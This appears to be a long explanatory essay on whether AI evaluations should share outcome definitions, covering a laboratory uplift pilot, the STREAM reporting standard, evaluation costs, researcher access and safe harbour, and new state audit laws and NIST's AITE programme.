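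In September 2025, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, asked NIST for a wider range of methods in its planned standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). It said that evaluation is "pluralistic" and that TEVV is one approach among several. It wanted the standard to acknowledge benchmarking, adversarial safety tests, studies of real-world impact, and exploratory tests that look for behaviour nobody predicted. A fixed list of outcomes would be especially hard to apply to exploratory tests, because the evaluator doesn't know in advance what the outcome will be.

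Hugging Face also praised NIST for avoiding prescriptive methods, and NIST had already said that the draft would not focus on specific methods. But Hugging Face still asked for some common rules, including guidance on accepted thresholds for validity and reliability, and criteria for retiring benchmarks that have become too easy.

### A laboratory study of "uplift"

A stronger challenge to standard outcomes came from researchers who tried to measure one. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, December 2025) reports a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The researchers recruited ten employees with no laboratory experience and randomly assigned five to use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five to use the internet alone. Participants had to insert a loop of DNA into *E. coli* bacteria, make the bacteria produce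 proinsulin (a precursor of insulin), and prepare a sample for a laboratory test to confirm the proinsulin was present. The work took about three days, and each participant had two attempts.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Laboratory test confirmed proinsulin | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

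Depending on the outcome, people with AI succeeded 3 times, 1.3 times or 1.5 times as often as people without it. None of these ratios is reliable. Even if AI made no difference, a gap as large as the one on the first attempt would appear about half the time in groups this small. The researchers also helped participants who got stuck, which probably reduced the differences between the groups.

Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that uplift "is not well defined" and that evaluators should base its definition on an explicit account of who might cause harm and how. For a lone novice who wants to cause a disturbance, uplift might mean finishing a procedure with limited equipment. For someone who wants to poison particular people, it might mean producing enough of a purified toxin, and a study could use the yield of a harmless substance as a proxy. A single standard outcome would suit at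 most one of these cases.

The researchers also wanted observations of how participants use AI to count as much as the numerical results. While designing the study, they had tried a version of ChatGPT with voice and video. It repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none, and volunteers found the interface distracting and used text instead. The o1 model largely avoided these errors, but its long answers slowed people down. A pass rate would not have captured any of these problems. The observations also helped the researchers identify a possible safeguard, which was to have models refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment.

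Romero-Severson and colleagues object mainly to fixing the outcome before anyone has watched people use the system. This conflicts with the trial guidelines that ask researchers to choose one main outcome in advance. They also say that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies because people and circumstances vary too much. That seems too strong. Even the inconclusive novice trial could rule out a very large uplift, and someone deciding whether to release a model needs that kind of answer. Observations are better than hypothesis tests for discovering what to measure next. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend large studies, possibly run by a consortium, to find where uplift occurs, followed by benchmarks based on the findings.

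### A minimum set and a limited budget

Supporters of shared definitions reply that a standard can be a minimum. In medicine, a core outcome set is an agreed minimum list of outcomes that every trial on a condition should report. According to the COMET Initiative's *About COMET*, a core set doesn't restrict a study to the listed outcomes, and researchers should continue to explore others. An AI standard that required tests for three harms would likewise leave everyone free to test for a fourth.

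Critics reply that this freedom is of little use to a team that has spent its budget on the first three. Romero-Severson and colleagues estimate that a single laboratory uplift study could take weeks to months. The Network expects that third-party evaluators will often be short of resources, and leaves open what they should prioritise. Many would presumably do only what the standard requires.

But a shared test should cost less than one a team designs alone. Suppose each standard test in the invented example costs two-thirds as much as a self-designed one. Each team can then run all three and still afford one test of its own choice. The table compares this arrangement with the earlier ones, again assuming that the dangerous harm is equally likely to be any of the ten.

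| Arrangement | Harms covered | Comparable results per standard harm | Chance of finding the dangerous harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 8 | None | 52% |
| All teams run only the three standard tests | 3 | 5 | 29% |
| Standard tests plus one other each, chosen jointly | 8 | 5 | 51% |
| Standard tests plus one other each, chosen at random | 6.8 on average | 5 | 48% |
| Three teams run the standard tests, two test other harms | 9 | 3 | 52% |

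One extra test per team recovers nearly all the loss, even if the teams don't coordinate. The saving of a third is a made-up figure, however, and would probably be harder to achieve in a human trial than in a benchmark, because a trial team still has to recruit and supervise participants.

The last arrangement in the table does not depend on any saving. It follows Holmstrom and Milgrom's finding that employers should give easily measured tasks to one worker and the remaining tasks to another, so that rewards for the first kind don't draw effort away from the second. In AI evaluation, this would mean paying some teams to run the standard tests and others to investigate harms outside them. Funders would have to accept that the second group's results may be hard to compare with anyone else's.

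## The case for standardising reports and leaving measures open

Under the third position, evaluators would share a reporting standard but choose their own measures. A team could then study a harm that no committee has listed, and readers could still see exactly what it did. A reporting standard should also be easier to agree on than a set of measures. People who disagree about whether a novice's pass rate or the yield of a toxin is the better outcome can still agree that a report should name the model version, the safeguards and the comparison condition.

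Regulators already work in roughly this way. El Filali and Bedar (2026) point out in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" but doesn't specify any. They find similar restraint at NIST and the US Food and Drug Administration, and attribute it to how quickly detailed rules would go out of date. The drawback is that developers have to decide for themselves what the obligation means.

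### How STREAM works

STREAM is a standard for model reports, the documents that developers publish about the testing of a new model. Its first version has 28 criteria in six groups and covers benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) present it in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, having revised it after feedback from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

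| Group | Criteria | Examples of what developers disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat the test informs, the scores that would cause concern, a sample question |
| Construction and grading | 9 | Number of questions, answer format, who wrote and applied the grading rules |
| Elicitation | 3 | Model version, active safeguards, prompts and tools |
| Performance | 3 | Average or best score, uncertainty, results under other conditions |
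| Baseline | 5 | Human performance, or a reason for omitting it and another comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, any disagreements |

Six of the criteria concern the grading of open-ended answers and two apply only when there is no human baseline, so a multiple-choice test with a human baseline has to meet 20.

Each criterion has a minimum requirement, which earns half a point, and further requirements for a full point. On the uncertainty criterion, for example, a developer who reports only a score of 47.3% gets nothing. Adding a 95% confidence interval of 42.1% to 52.5% earns half a point, and stating that the result comes from ten runs of the benchmark earns the other half. Graders count only what appears in the model report, so a developer gets no credit for a human baseline that appears only in the benchmark's original paper. Developers may withhold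 dangerous details if they share them with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include its statement in the report.

A high grade doesn't mean the test was good or the model is safe. A developer could get full marks for a badly designed benchmark by describing it well enough for outsiders to find the flaws. McCaslin and colleagues award half points to recognise good-faith efforts, but consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it fully satisfies every criterion.

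### Grading OpenAI's o3 report

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) graded three model reports against the STREAM standard. The reports were from spring 2025, before STREAM existed. All three researchers had helped write the standard, but they sent their grades to the companies for comment before finalising them. One report, for OpenAI's o3, included an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test, a SecureBio benchmark in which models troubleshoot laboratory protocols. The table compares OpenAI's reporting of that test with six of STREAM's criteria.

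| What STREAM requires | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|
| A sample question and answer | None |
| Answer format, and any departure from the designers' method | Format (choose one answer), but not how this choice might affect the results |
| Elicitation methods | Too little detail for half a point |
| A measure of uncertainty | No labelled confidence interval |
| Human performance | Expert score included |
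| Evidence that would have changed the conclusion | Not specific enough for half a point |

The answer format affected the comparison between o3 and the older o1. In OpenAI's report, both models scored 59%, which suggests no progress. SecureBio's recommended version, published after OpenAI's report, is harder because the model has to identify every correct answer instead of picking one. When SecureBio tested both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format, and a fuller explanation could have warned readers that the easier version might hide a difference. But to measure that difference, SecureBio had to test both models again under the same conditions.

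Human baselines have a similar problem. In its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others. Readers can learn much more about the model's ability from this comparison. But on the virology test, the experts took a harder version than Gemini did, so the comparison favours Gemini.

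Performance varied widely within and between reports. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one o3 benchmark but only 8 of 22 for another. Google DeepMind met at most 5 of 19 for any benchmark. Sixteen criteria were at least partly met in at least one of the three reports, so the companies could have improved considerably by adopting each other's reporting practices. No company even partly met the other seven, which included providing a sample question. Anthropic, for example, described a private 33-question test of bioweapons knowledge without showing a question, so readers couldn't tell whether the test required factual recall or planning.

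The grades involved some judgement. For most benchmarks, two of the three graders worked independently, then all three discussed disagreements and occasionally settled them by majority vote. Reed and colleagues accept that reasonable people could have graded some items differently. They examined three of the most detailed reports available in spring 2025, and current practice may be better.

### Reporting on human uplift studies

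McCaslin and colleagues left human uplift studies out of the 28 criteria, partly because they lacked time and partly because these studies involve questions that benchmarks don't. After interviewing people who had run such studies, they published preliminary guidance on four issues.

The first is the task, because evaluators have to replace a dangerous agent with a harmless one, which may be easier or harder to make. They also have to choose between following a whole route to harm and examining one step closely. Many interviewees strongly doubted that planning an experiment on a computer was a realistic substitute for doing it. The second is recruitment, because nobody can recruit terrorists for a trial, and a developer's own employees may be more technically skilled than many attackers.

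The other two issues, control groups that get help from AI and participants who differ in how well they use it, also came up in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues. Most of the people McCaslin and colleagues interviewed thought safety studies should train participants or recruit people who already knew the tools. Training only the AI group creates a problem, because the lessons might also teach some biology.

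McCaslin and colleagues conclude that there may be no single task design for evaluators to use in every case. They want evaluators to disclose as much as they safely can about how they chose the task, whom they counted as a novice, what AI training they gave participants and how they checked that participants followed the rules. This is a good argument for standardising reports, since the experts disagree with some common designs but still need to understand the results. Unlike the benchmark criteria, the guidance has no minimum requirements or points, so readers can't use it to grade a trial.

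### Shared questions at four levels

Another way to leave measures open is to standardise the questions that evaluators answer. The *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) from the Center for Global Development, a think tank, does this for AI products such as maths tutors and advice services for farmers in low- and middle-income countries. The Center convened 30 experts because engineers tended to overlook a product's effects on people, while economists who measured those effects tended to neglect the technology. The playbook has four levels, each with a "Minimum Viable Evaluation".

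| Level | Question | What the builder chooses | What the minimum requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Does the AI system work as intended? | Two or three qualities to score, and their pass marks | A safety measure, 30–50 test items, expert review |
| Product | Do people use it and return? | Improvements to test | Activation (used once) and retention (used repeatedly) |
| User | Does it change what people think, feel and do? | The belief or behaviour that matters most | A behavioural measure, a short self-report, an early warning of harm |
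| Impact | Does it improve development outcomes? | The outcome, such as learning, illness or income | A comparison group, control of product versions, cost data |

The playbook therefore prescribes mainly questions and procedures, and names specific outcomes only at the product level. Builders can define even those outcomes differently. One tutoring service might count a pupil as retained after two visits in a month, while another might require a visit every week, so their retention figures would measure different things. At the impact level, builders also choose what to compare their product with, such as a teacher, a simpler chatbot or a paper-based process.

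The four questions make it harder to present one kind of success as another. Pupils can use a tutoring app heavily without learning anything, so good figures at the product level don't establish impact. The Center warns that no single lower-level measure reliably predicts long-term outcomes, though it suggests that builders could combine several into a proxy. A developer can satisfy STREAM by fully describing one narrow test, whereas a builder who follows the playbook has to consider all four questions and can see which ones remain unanswered.

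### Whether the science must come first

Some researchers think that evaluators don't yet understand what they are measuring well enough to standardise the measures. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that a science of evaluation needs theories that produce testable hypotheses about AI systems, and instruments whose results are consistent and hold outside the test. Researchers must also keep revising both the instruments and the concepts behind them. Most fixed benchmarks don't meet these requirements, because developers build them quickly and expect them to lose much of their value within months.

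The concept of car safety has changed over time. The industry first blamed accidents on drivers and responded with lessons, licences and laws against drunk driving. Deaths kept rising, and attention moved to seat belts and the design of the car, or its "crashworthiness". In Europe, crashworthiness later came to include the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. A standard that had permanently defined road safety as driver behaviour would have left out car design and the protection it can give people outside the car.

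"Misinformation" from AI may be at a similarly early stage. Weidinger and colleagues divide it into whether a model's statements are accurate, whether people believe them, and how they spread. Evaluators can judge accuracy from the model's output, but they need studies with people to measure belief, and studies of the wider systems in which people use AI to measure spread. A standard written today would probably cover only accuracy. Weidinger and colleagues report that by December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people interact with it.

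This argues for keeping measures open to revision, but not necessarily for waiting to standardise them. In another example from Weidinger and colleagues, early thermometers gave conflicting readings, which led people to build more reliable ones and eventually to understand temperature better. The conflict was informative only because people were trying to measure the same thing. Likewise, the United States set car safety standards before the concept of crashworthiness was settled. Weidinger and colleagues cite the campaigner Ralph Nader's view that enforcement was a large part of those standards' success, and they want AI evaluation to have shared tools and stronger institutions too. Provisional measures with scheduled revisions would fit their argument at least as well as having no common measures.

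Reporting standards may not leave measures entirely open. Model Cards, an earlier reporting template, included separate results for different demographic groups. Developers had to measure those results to fill in that part, and the practice spread. STREAM's criteria on human baselines could have the same effect. People who worry about narrow measurement therefore have reason to examine reporting templates as well as lists of outcomes.

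### When disclosure is not enough

Disclosure sometimes lets readers make two results comparable themselves. SecureBio compared a pre-release model with two others that had refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in some of its biology tests. If a model refuses 50 of 100 questions and answers 40 of the rest correctly, its score is 40% overall but 80% on the questions it attempted. Readers who know the number of refusals can calculate both scores. The 80% may still overstate the model's ability, since it might have done worse on the questions it refused.

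Readers can't correct for changes in the test itself. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI warned that readers should generally not compare its latest results directly with scores from earlier reports, because its graders, datasets and other details change over time. Readers who want to know whether models have become safer since those reports need OpenAI or someone else to run the same test on the older and newer models.

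Even so, better disclosure would explain a lot that is now unclear. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 published results on 635 benchmarks. Where more than one organisation had reported the same measure, the scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Readers often can't find out why, because 96.5% of model, benchmark and metric combinations lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result. But 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs had results from only one party, so there is no second result to compare. Full disclosure would still help someone repeat those tests.

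Leaving measures open also lets developers choose tests on which their models look safe. STREAM offers partial protection, since developers get full credit for some criteria only if they say whether they set their thresholds before testing and registered their interpretation publicly or with a credible third party. This requirement makes it harder to reinterpret a bad score afterwards, but does little about tests that a developer never ran or left out of the report.

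### The cost of a long checklist

Long reporting requirements could exclude the small teams that shared definitions are supposed to help. Under STREAM, each multiple-choice benchmark with a human baseline has 15 criteria, and developers can answer another five, on interpretation, once for the whole report. A team reporting eight such benchmarks would have to address 125 items. McCaslin and colleagues reply that many items need only a few sentences, that teams can describe shared methods once, and that their three-page template may even save time.

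The work needed to give an answer can cost more than writing it down. In one of STREAM's invented examples of good reporting, 15 experts receive $200 an hour for a test lasting up to eight hours, or up to $24,000 in total before bonuses. A team that can't afford this can still get full credit if it explains why, gives a rough estimate of the cost and provides a well-justified alternative comparison. A small developer, for example, could compare its model's score with that of a more capable model.

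Reuel and colleagues think checklists duplicate work and note that developers have rarely adopted them. Their alternative, Evaluation Cards, uses software to collect details that evaluators have already published, and it accepts incomplete records. The EvalEval Coalition, the research group behind the project, treats a missing detail as "a claim not made" and displays the gap. This takes evaluators very little work, but the software can't collect what nobody published. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation that Reuel and colleagues looked for. A visible gap may also put little pressure on a developer that has a reason not to fill it.

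One compromise is to have every evaluator complete a short list of requirements, while developers who use a result to claim that a model is safe would complete the full list. STREAM's half points create two tiers within each criterion, but a team seeking even partial credit throughout still has to address every criterion that applies. A shorter list would have to omit some criteria. Reuel and colleagues asked practitioners which missing details prevented them from using a result and which were only helpful to have, and that seems a sensible way to choose what to omit.

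For benchmarks, the EvalEval Coalition already asks developers for a fairly short set of details: the settings for generating answers, the limits on reasoning and output length, the harness, its version and how it handles long inputs, the test set, and the number of attempts. A human uplift study would also need to describe its participants, their training and the comparison condition. Even a small team should have most of this information, because it had to make these choices to run the test.

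## What decides who can evaluate

Shared definitions would bring in more evaluators only if the lack of them is keeping people out. A team with a ready-made task still needs money to run it, access to the right model and, for some work, official permission. Any of these could be a larger obstacle than the lack of shared definitions.

### What evaluators complain about

Some of the clearest complaints about missing definitions come from people who test AI systems for clients. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, says that in every engagement she has had to help the client define what "good" means. One client in the car industry worried that an AI assistant would distract drivers. No benchmark covered this, so her team had to invent a test. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, says that when every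 firm invents its own tests, their numbers are hard to compare.

These complaints are more about growing an evaluation business than entering the field. Chowdhury and Brown already run such businesses, and for them a missing definition adds hours to each contract. Both say the field needs other things too. Brown would build accreditation first, because clients "can't really tell who's legitimate", and he wants specialist insurance for evaluators. Fathom itself argues that unclear liability discourages people from entering the field, since nobody has settled who is responsible when a system passes an evaluation and later causes harm. Fathom has an interest in the answer, as the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists it as the source of a California bill to give some evaluators official recognition.

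Many speakers at a workshop in October 2024 wanted both legal protection and shared terminology, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). Deb Raji, a researcher who had worked as an auditor, described three barriers: no protection against retaliation, little standardisation of audits, and little accountability for the companies audited. Lauren McIlvenny, who works on AI security at Carnegie Mellon University, urged people to fix problems instead of arguing about definitions.

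Like the interviews by Paskov and colleagues, this testimony comes from people who overcame the barriers, so it can't show which ones matter most. A budget can at least show how much of the cost a shared definition would remove.

### What an evaluation costs

Tests of AI agents cost more than question-and-answer benchmarks because the evaluator pays for every step an agent takes. For the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor and colleagues reported spending about $40,000 to run nine models on nine agent benchmarks. The 21,730 runs cost an average of $1.84 each.

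The newest models can cost far more to evaluate. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., November 2025) found that the cost of running benchmarks was rising by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, even though the price of any given level of performance was falling. Evaluators who want to test the best current model have to pay that rising cost. Harder tasks also need longer runs. Epoch AI's September 2026 set of Erdős problems allows $300 or 72 hours per problem. If three models each made one attempt at 20 such problems and spent the full $300 each time, the total would be $18,000.

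In human trials, the main expense is people's time. The novice trial by Hong and colleagues scheduled each of its 153 participants for 39 four-hour sessions, a total of 23,868 hours if everyone had attended every session. At an assumed $25 an hour, participants' pay alone would be almost $600,000. Expert baselines are shorter but cost more per hour. In an invented example, McCaslin and colleagues budgeted $24,000 for 15 experts.

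A small team might choose between two projects. One is an agent benchmark with 100 tasks, where the team runs three models five times on each task, for 1,500 runs in total. The other is a human uplift study with 110 participants who each spend eight hours on a task. The figures below assume that staff cost $60 an hour and participants $25, and that each run costs the same as on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Designing the tasks takes 400 staff hours, while choosing and checking existing tasks from a shared library takes 40.

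| Item | Benchmark | Benchmark with library | Human trial | Human trial with library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designing or checking tasks | $24,000 | $2,400 | $24,000 | $2,400 |
| Model use, space and materials | $2,800 | $2,800 | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| Participants' pay | – | – | $22,000 | $22,000 |
| Supervising participants | – | – | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Scoring and analysis | $9,000 | $9,000 | $9,000 | $9,000 |
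| Total | $35,800 | $14,200 | $78,000 | $56,400 |

The library saves $21,600 on either project, which is 60% of the benchmark's cost but only 28% of the trial's. A group with $20,000 could afford the benchmark only with the library, and couldn't afford the trial even then.

The benchmark's advantage depends on cheap runs. If run costs triple, the library saves 52% of the total, and if they rise eighteenfold, it saves 26%. If every run used Epoch's full $300 allowance, the runs would cost $450,000 and the library would save less than 5%. The team could test older models or fewer of them, but its results would be less useful to anyone deciding whether to release a new one.

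These budgets are invented, and the hours spent on design are their least certain figure. A laboratory task that stands in for a dangerous one could take far longer than 400 hours to develop, which would make a tested version more valuable. But even with a tested task, the trial team would need at least $54,000 for everything else. Shared definitions therefore give the most help to people who were already fairly close to affording an evaluation.

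### Getting the right model

A shared definition can require evaluators to state which version of a model they tested, but only the developer can keep that version available for the weeks a trial may last. That is why the practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed wanted access to fixed versions.

To find out what a model could contribute to an attack, an evaluator also needs a version without safeguards, like the versions used in the novice trial. Government evaluators often get one. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) describes agreements that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed with NIST's AI centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The agreements let government staff test models before and after release and work in classified settings. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and developers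 frequently gave it models with reduced or removed safeguards.

If CAISI published its tasks and scoring rules, a university team could use them and still be unable to repeat CAISI's evaluations, because the team would be testing the public model and CAISI the unrestricted one. They would be measuring the same outcome for different interventions.

Developers have reasons to limit access, including the risk that someone steals or misuses an unrestricted model. Evaluators also have reason to keep their test questions secret, since a developer that sees them might train on them. Software could ease both concerns. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announces joint research with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds tools for computing on data that its owner keeps private. The goal is to allow rigorous tests when the model, the data or the benchmark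 has to stay confidential. If this works, a developer could let more outsiders run tests without handing over the model. For now it is a research agreement, and evaluators can't apply to it for access.

### Permission from the developer's lawyers

Some evaluators have access to a model but risk punishment for testing it. For example, a researcher may want to know whether a chatbot's safeguards would stop someone seeking help with malware. The obvious test is to try to bypass the safeguards, which is called jailbreaking. Developers' terms of service may forbid this, and a researcher who does it anyway could lose their account or face legal action.

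Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) summarises a review of seven leading developers' policies, none of which offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluators. Some rewarded people who found security flaws, but few gave similar encouragement to safety research. Yet many AI companies had promised at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, a commitment not to punish people who test a system in good faith. The findings date from February 2025, and companies may have changed their terms since.

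Defining an outcome better does not remove this barrier. A jailbreak test would break the same terms however well it was specified, and publishing it could make the violation easier to notice.

How the law defines protected research affects who can evaluate AI systems. At the 2024 workshop, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council argued that existing legal protections for security testing should explicitly extend to AI problems such as bias, discrimination and toxic output. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting software flaws, uses "AI security" for protecting AI systems from the world and "AI safety" for protecting the world from AI systems. If a safe harbour covers only "security research", someone who tests a hiring tool for racial bias may not be protected. Evaluators would benefit from agreeing on a broad definition of protected research, which is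 separate from agreeing on what to measure.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, developers offered evaluators much closer access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that Sam Altman had pledged the same for OpenAI.

Embedded evaluators could see things that no outside test reveals, such as how staff respond when a model does something unexpected. But such access does not guarantee useful results, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure them. An evaluator could spend months inside a company, read thousands of documents, and leave with an impression that nobody else can check. The company might also decide which teams the evaluator meets or which findings may be published.

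Shared definitions could make this access more informative. Suppose evaluators at two companies agree beforehand to report the share of serious safety incidents that staff escalated within a day, using the same definition of "serious". Outsiders could then compare the companies, and an evaluator denied the incident records would have to report that the number was missing. Without such an agreement, outsiders would find it harder to tell whether the evaluators found no problem or never looked for one.

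A definition wouldn't give more people access, however. Any developer has room for only a few embedded evaluators, and if it picks them itself, a well-known institute will probably have a better chance than a newcomer. At the 2024 workshop, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI described the lack of clear frameworks for deciding which third-party evaluators are trustworthy, and in which areas. Formal recognition might solve that problem for people who can obtain it.

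### How a definition becomes a licence condition

Accreditation is formal recognition that a person or organization is qualified to carry out evaluations. It can make a voluntary definition nearly compulsory, even if no one bans the alternatives.

Suppose a standards body publishes a test of biological uplift that counts how many novices finish a laboratory task. At first, the test is voluntary. A legislature then requires developers to hire auditors who follow recognised standards, and this test is the only one for biological uplift. A university team instead measures how much material each person produces, because it believes that matters more. The team may be right, and it can still publish its study, but a developer can't use the study to satisfy the law, so the developer pays someone else to run the recognised test.

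California and Illinois passed three laws in 2026 that contain parts of this sequence. The laws cover different activities and differ in how much they leave to the evaluator.

| Law | What it covers | Who can qualify | Must developers use them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1405 | Audits of the internal controls needed to comply with state law, from 2029 | People, partnerships and corporations that register and meet rules on independence and competence | This law regulates auditors and doesn't itself require an audit |
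| California SB 813 | State designation as an independent verification organisation, with criteria due by 2028 | Auditors with demonstrated expertise, including universities and non-profits | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audits of large frontier developers, from 2028 | Independent third parties with demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting frontier-safety experts | Yes |

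### Registration in California

From 1 January 2029, the first law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026) bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. Applicants pay an annual fee limited to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. They submit their contact details, any accreditations they hold, and the procedure they follow, including the standards they apply and the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate or valid. The law requires no examination or particular degree. A small firm could probably meet these requirements. The state must publish a notice that registration isn't an endorsement.

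The rules for the audit itself are more demanding. The people assigned to it must together have the necessary skills. The auditor can't review its own work or have a financial interest that would impair its judgement. A person can't take part if, as an employee of the company, they had material responsibility for the subject of the audit within the past 12 months.

Registered auditors must also follow "widely recognized industry standards" to the extent that appropriate ones are available. Auditors in a field without such standards therefore have considerable freedom. The law names standards from NIST and the International Organization for Standardization among those an auditor might cite, so auditors in California could have to follow a voluntary NIST guideline if the industry comes to recognise it widely enough.

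Licensed accountants have an easier route. They must still register, but if they follow their own profession's rules, the law treats them as meeting its requirements on independence and competence, and treats their reports as adequate as long as the reports cover the required subjects. A firm of machine learning researchers has to satisfy each requirement directly.

Most evaluations that researchers publish fall outside AB 1405. A covered audit assesses the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, and an AI auditor works on behalf of a third party. A university team that tests a model's knowledge of virology for its own paper does neither, so it doesn't need to register.

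### State recognition for verifiers

The second California law is closer to accreditation in the usual sense. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must develop criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating independent verification organisations. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, identify suitable metrics and methods, employ qualified people and remain independent. Applicants may charge the companies they assess, but the payment can't depend on the result.

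Under SB 813, each applicant submits the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use, so a university could apply with a measure that nobody else has adopted. The agency then decides whether the submission counts as demonstrated expertise. When it writes the criteria, the agency must consider existing standards and, where practicable, align its criteria with existing professional ones to promote comparability. It must also create a procedure for suspending organisations that fail to follow "appropriate standards". An applicant with an unusual measure may therefore have more to explain than one that uses a familiar test.

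The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary and flexible. No developer has to hire a designated organisation, but developers may have an incentive to. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit performed under a standard identified through the law is relevant evidence, although it doesn't settle the case. A developer choosing between two equally good evaluations would have a reason to prefer the one a court is more likely to consider.

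### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 guarantees a market for independent audits by requiring large AI developers to have them. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first US law to do so. The law applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had, with their affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

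The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. Latham & Watkins expect few firms to qualify at first. Financial auditors may lack knowledge of AI safety, while safety researchers may lack experience of formal audits or the required independence. Because experience of contracting specialists counts, an accounting firm could qualify by hiring them as consultants. Individual researchers would then get some work on audits, but the firm would control them.

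Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that audits must be consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Those standards are well developed for company accounts. For frontier AI, definitions of outcomes and interventions could become part of the audit requirement through the term "best practices."

The audit mainly checks whether the developer keeps its promises and needn't involve new model tests. DLA Piper (2026) describes it as an audit of compliance with the section of the law on frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. If a developer promises in its framework to add safeguards once a model doubles novices' success on some task, the auditor checks whether the developer ran the test and kept the promise. The auditor could find full compliance even if the task measured the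 danger poorly.

A separate provision of the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* requires a developer's framework to cover the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of safeguards. According to Latham & Watkins, the similar provisions in California and New York are commitments that developers describe for themselves rather than a compulsory audit.

Recognition also brings access. An Illinois auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can forbid copying or even note-taking, but it can't refuse to provide the material. An unrecognised evaluator has no such right. The audit laws could widen the gap between evaluators who qualify and those who don't, even though outsiders can still publish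 as freely as before.

### NIST's July 2026 programme

In July 2026, NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) to remove several barriers to evaluation. The programme tests AI models on unseen data. NIST supplies common data, metrics and scoring, and keeps the tests in a closed environment so that developers can't train on them (NIST, 2026). Participants can contribute either a model or a dataset with a task.

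The programme is open to anyone who accepts its rules and participation agreement. NIST's *FAQs* tell data providers that they receive measurements of top models on their own task "without having to conduct the evaluation yourself". A fire service with thousands of labelled emergency images could learn which models recognise fires without hiring engineers or paying for the test infrastructure. This is probably the clearest case in which shared testing arrangements let an organisation evaluate models when it otherwise couldn't.

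In practice, access is still narrow. NIST's road map has four phases, and the first will take "a very limited number" of additional tests and models. Models join a first-come, first-served queue. NIST chooses the early data providers by how easily it can integrate their tests and how much impact it expects from them. Providers propose the tasks, but NIST decides which ones to run. A complicated task that needs human judges seems to be at a disadvantage, even if it is important.

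NIST's *AITE Overview* lists the first three tasks, all of which give a model text and an image and ask for a text answer.

| Task | Trials | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling quantum dots (tiny devices that confine electrons) | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Checking variations in the human genome | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognising public safety events | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

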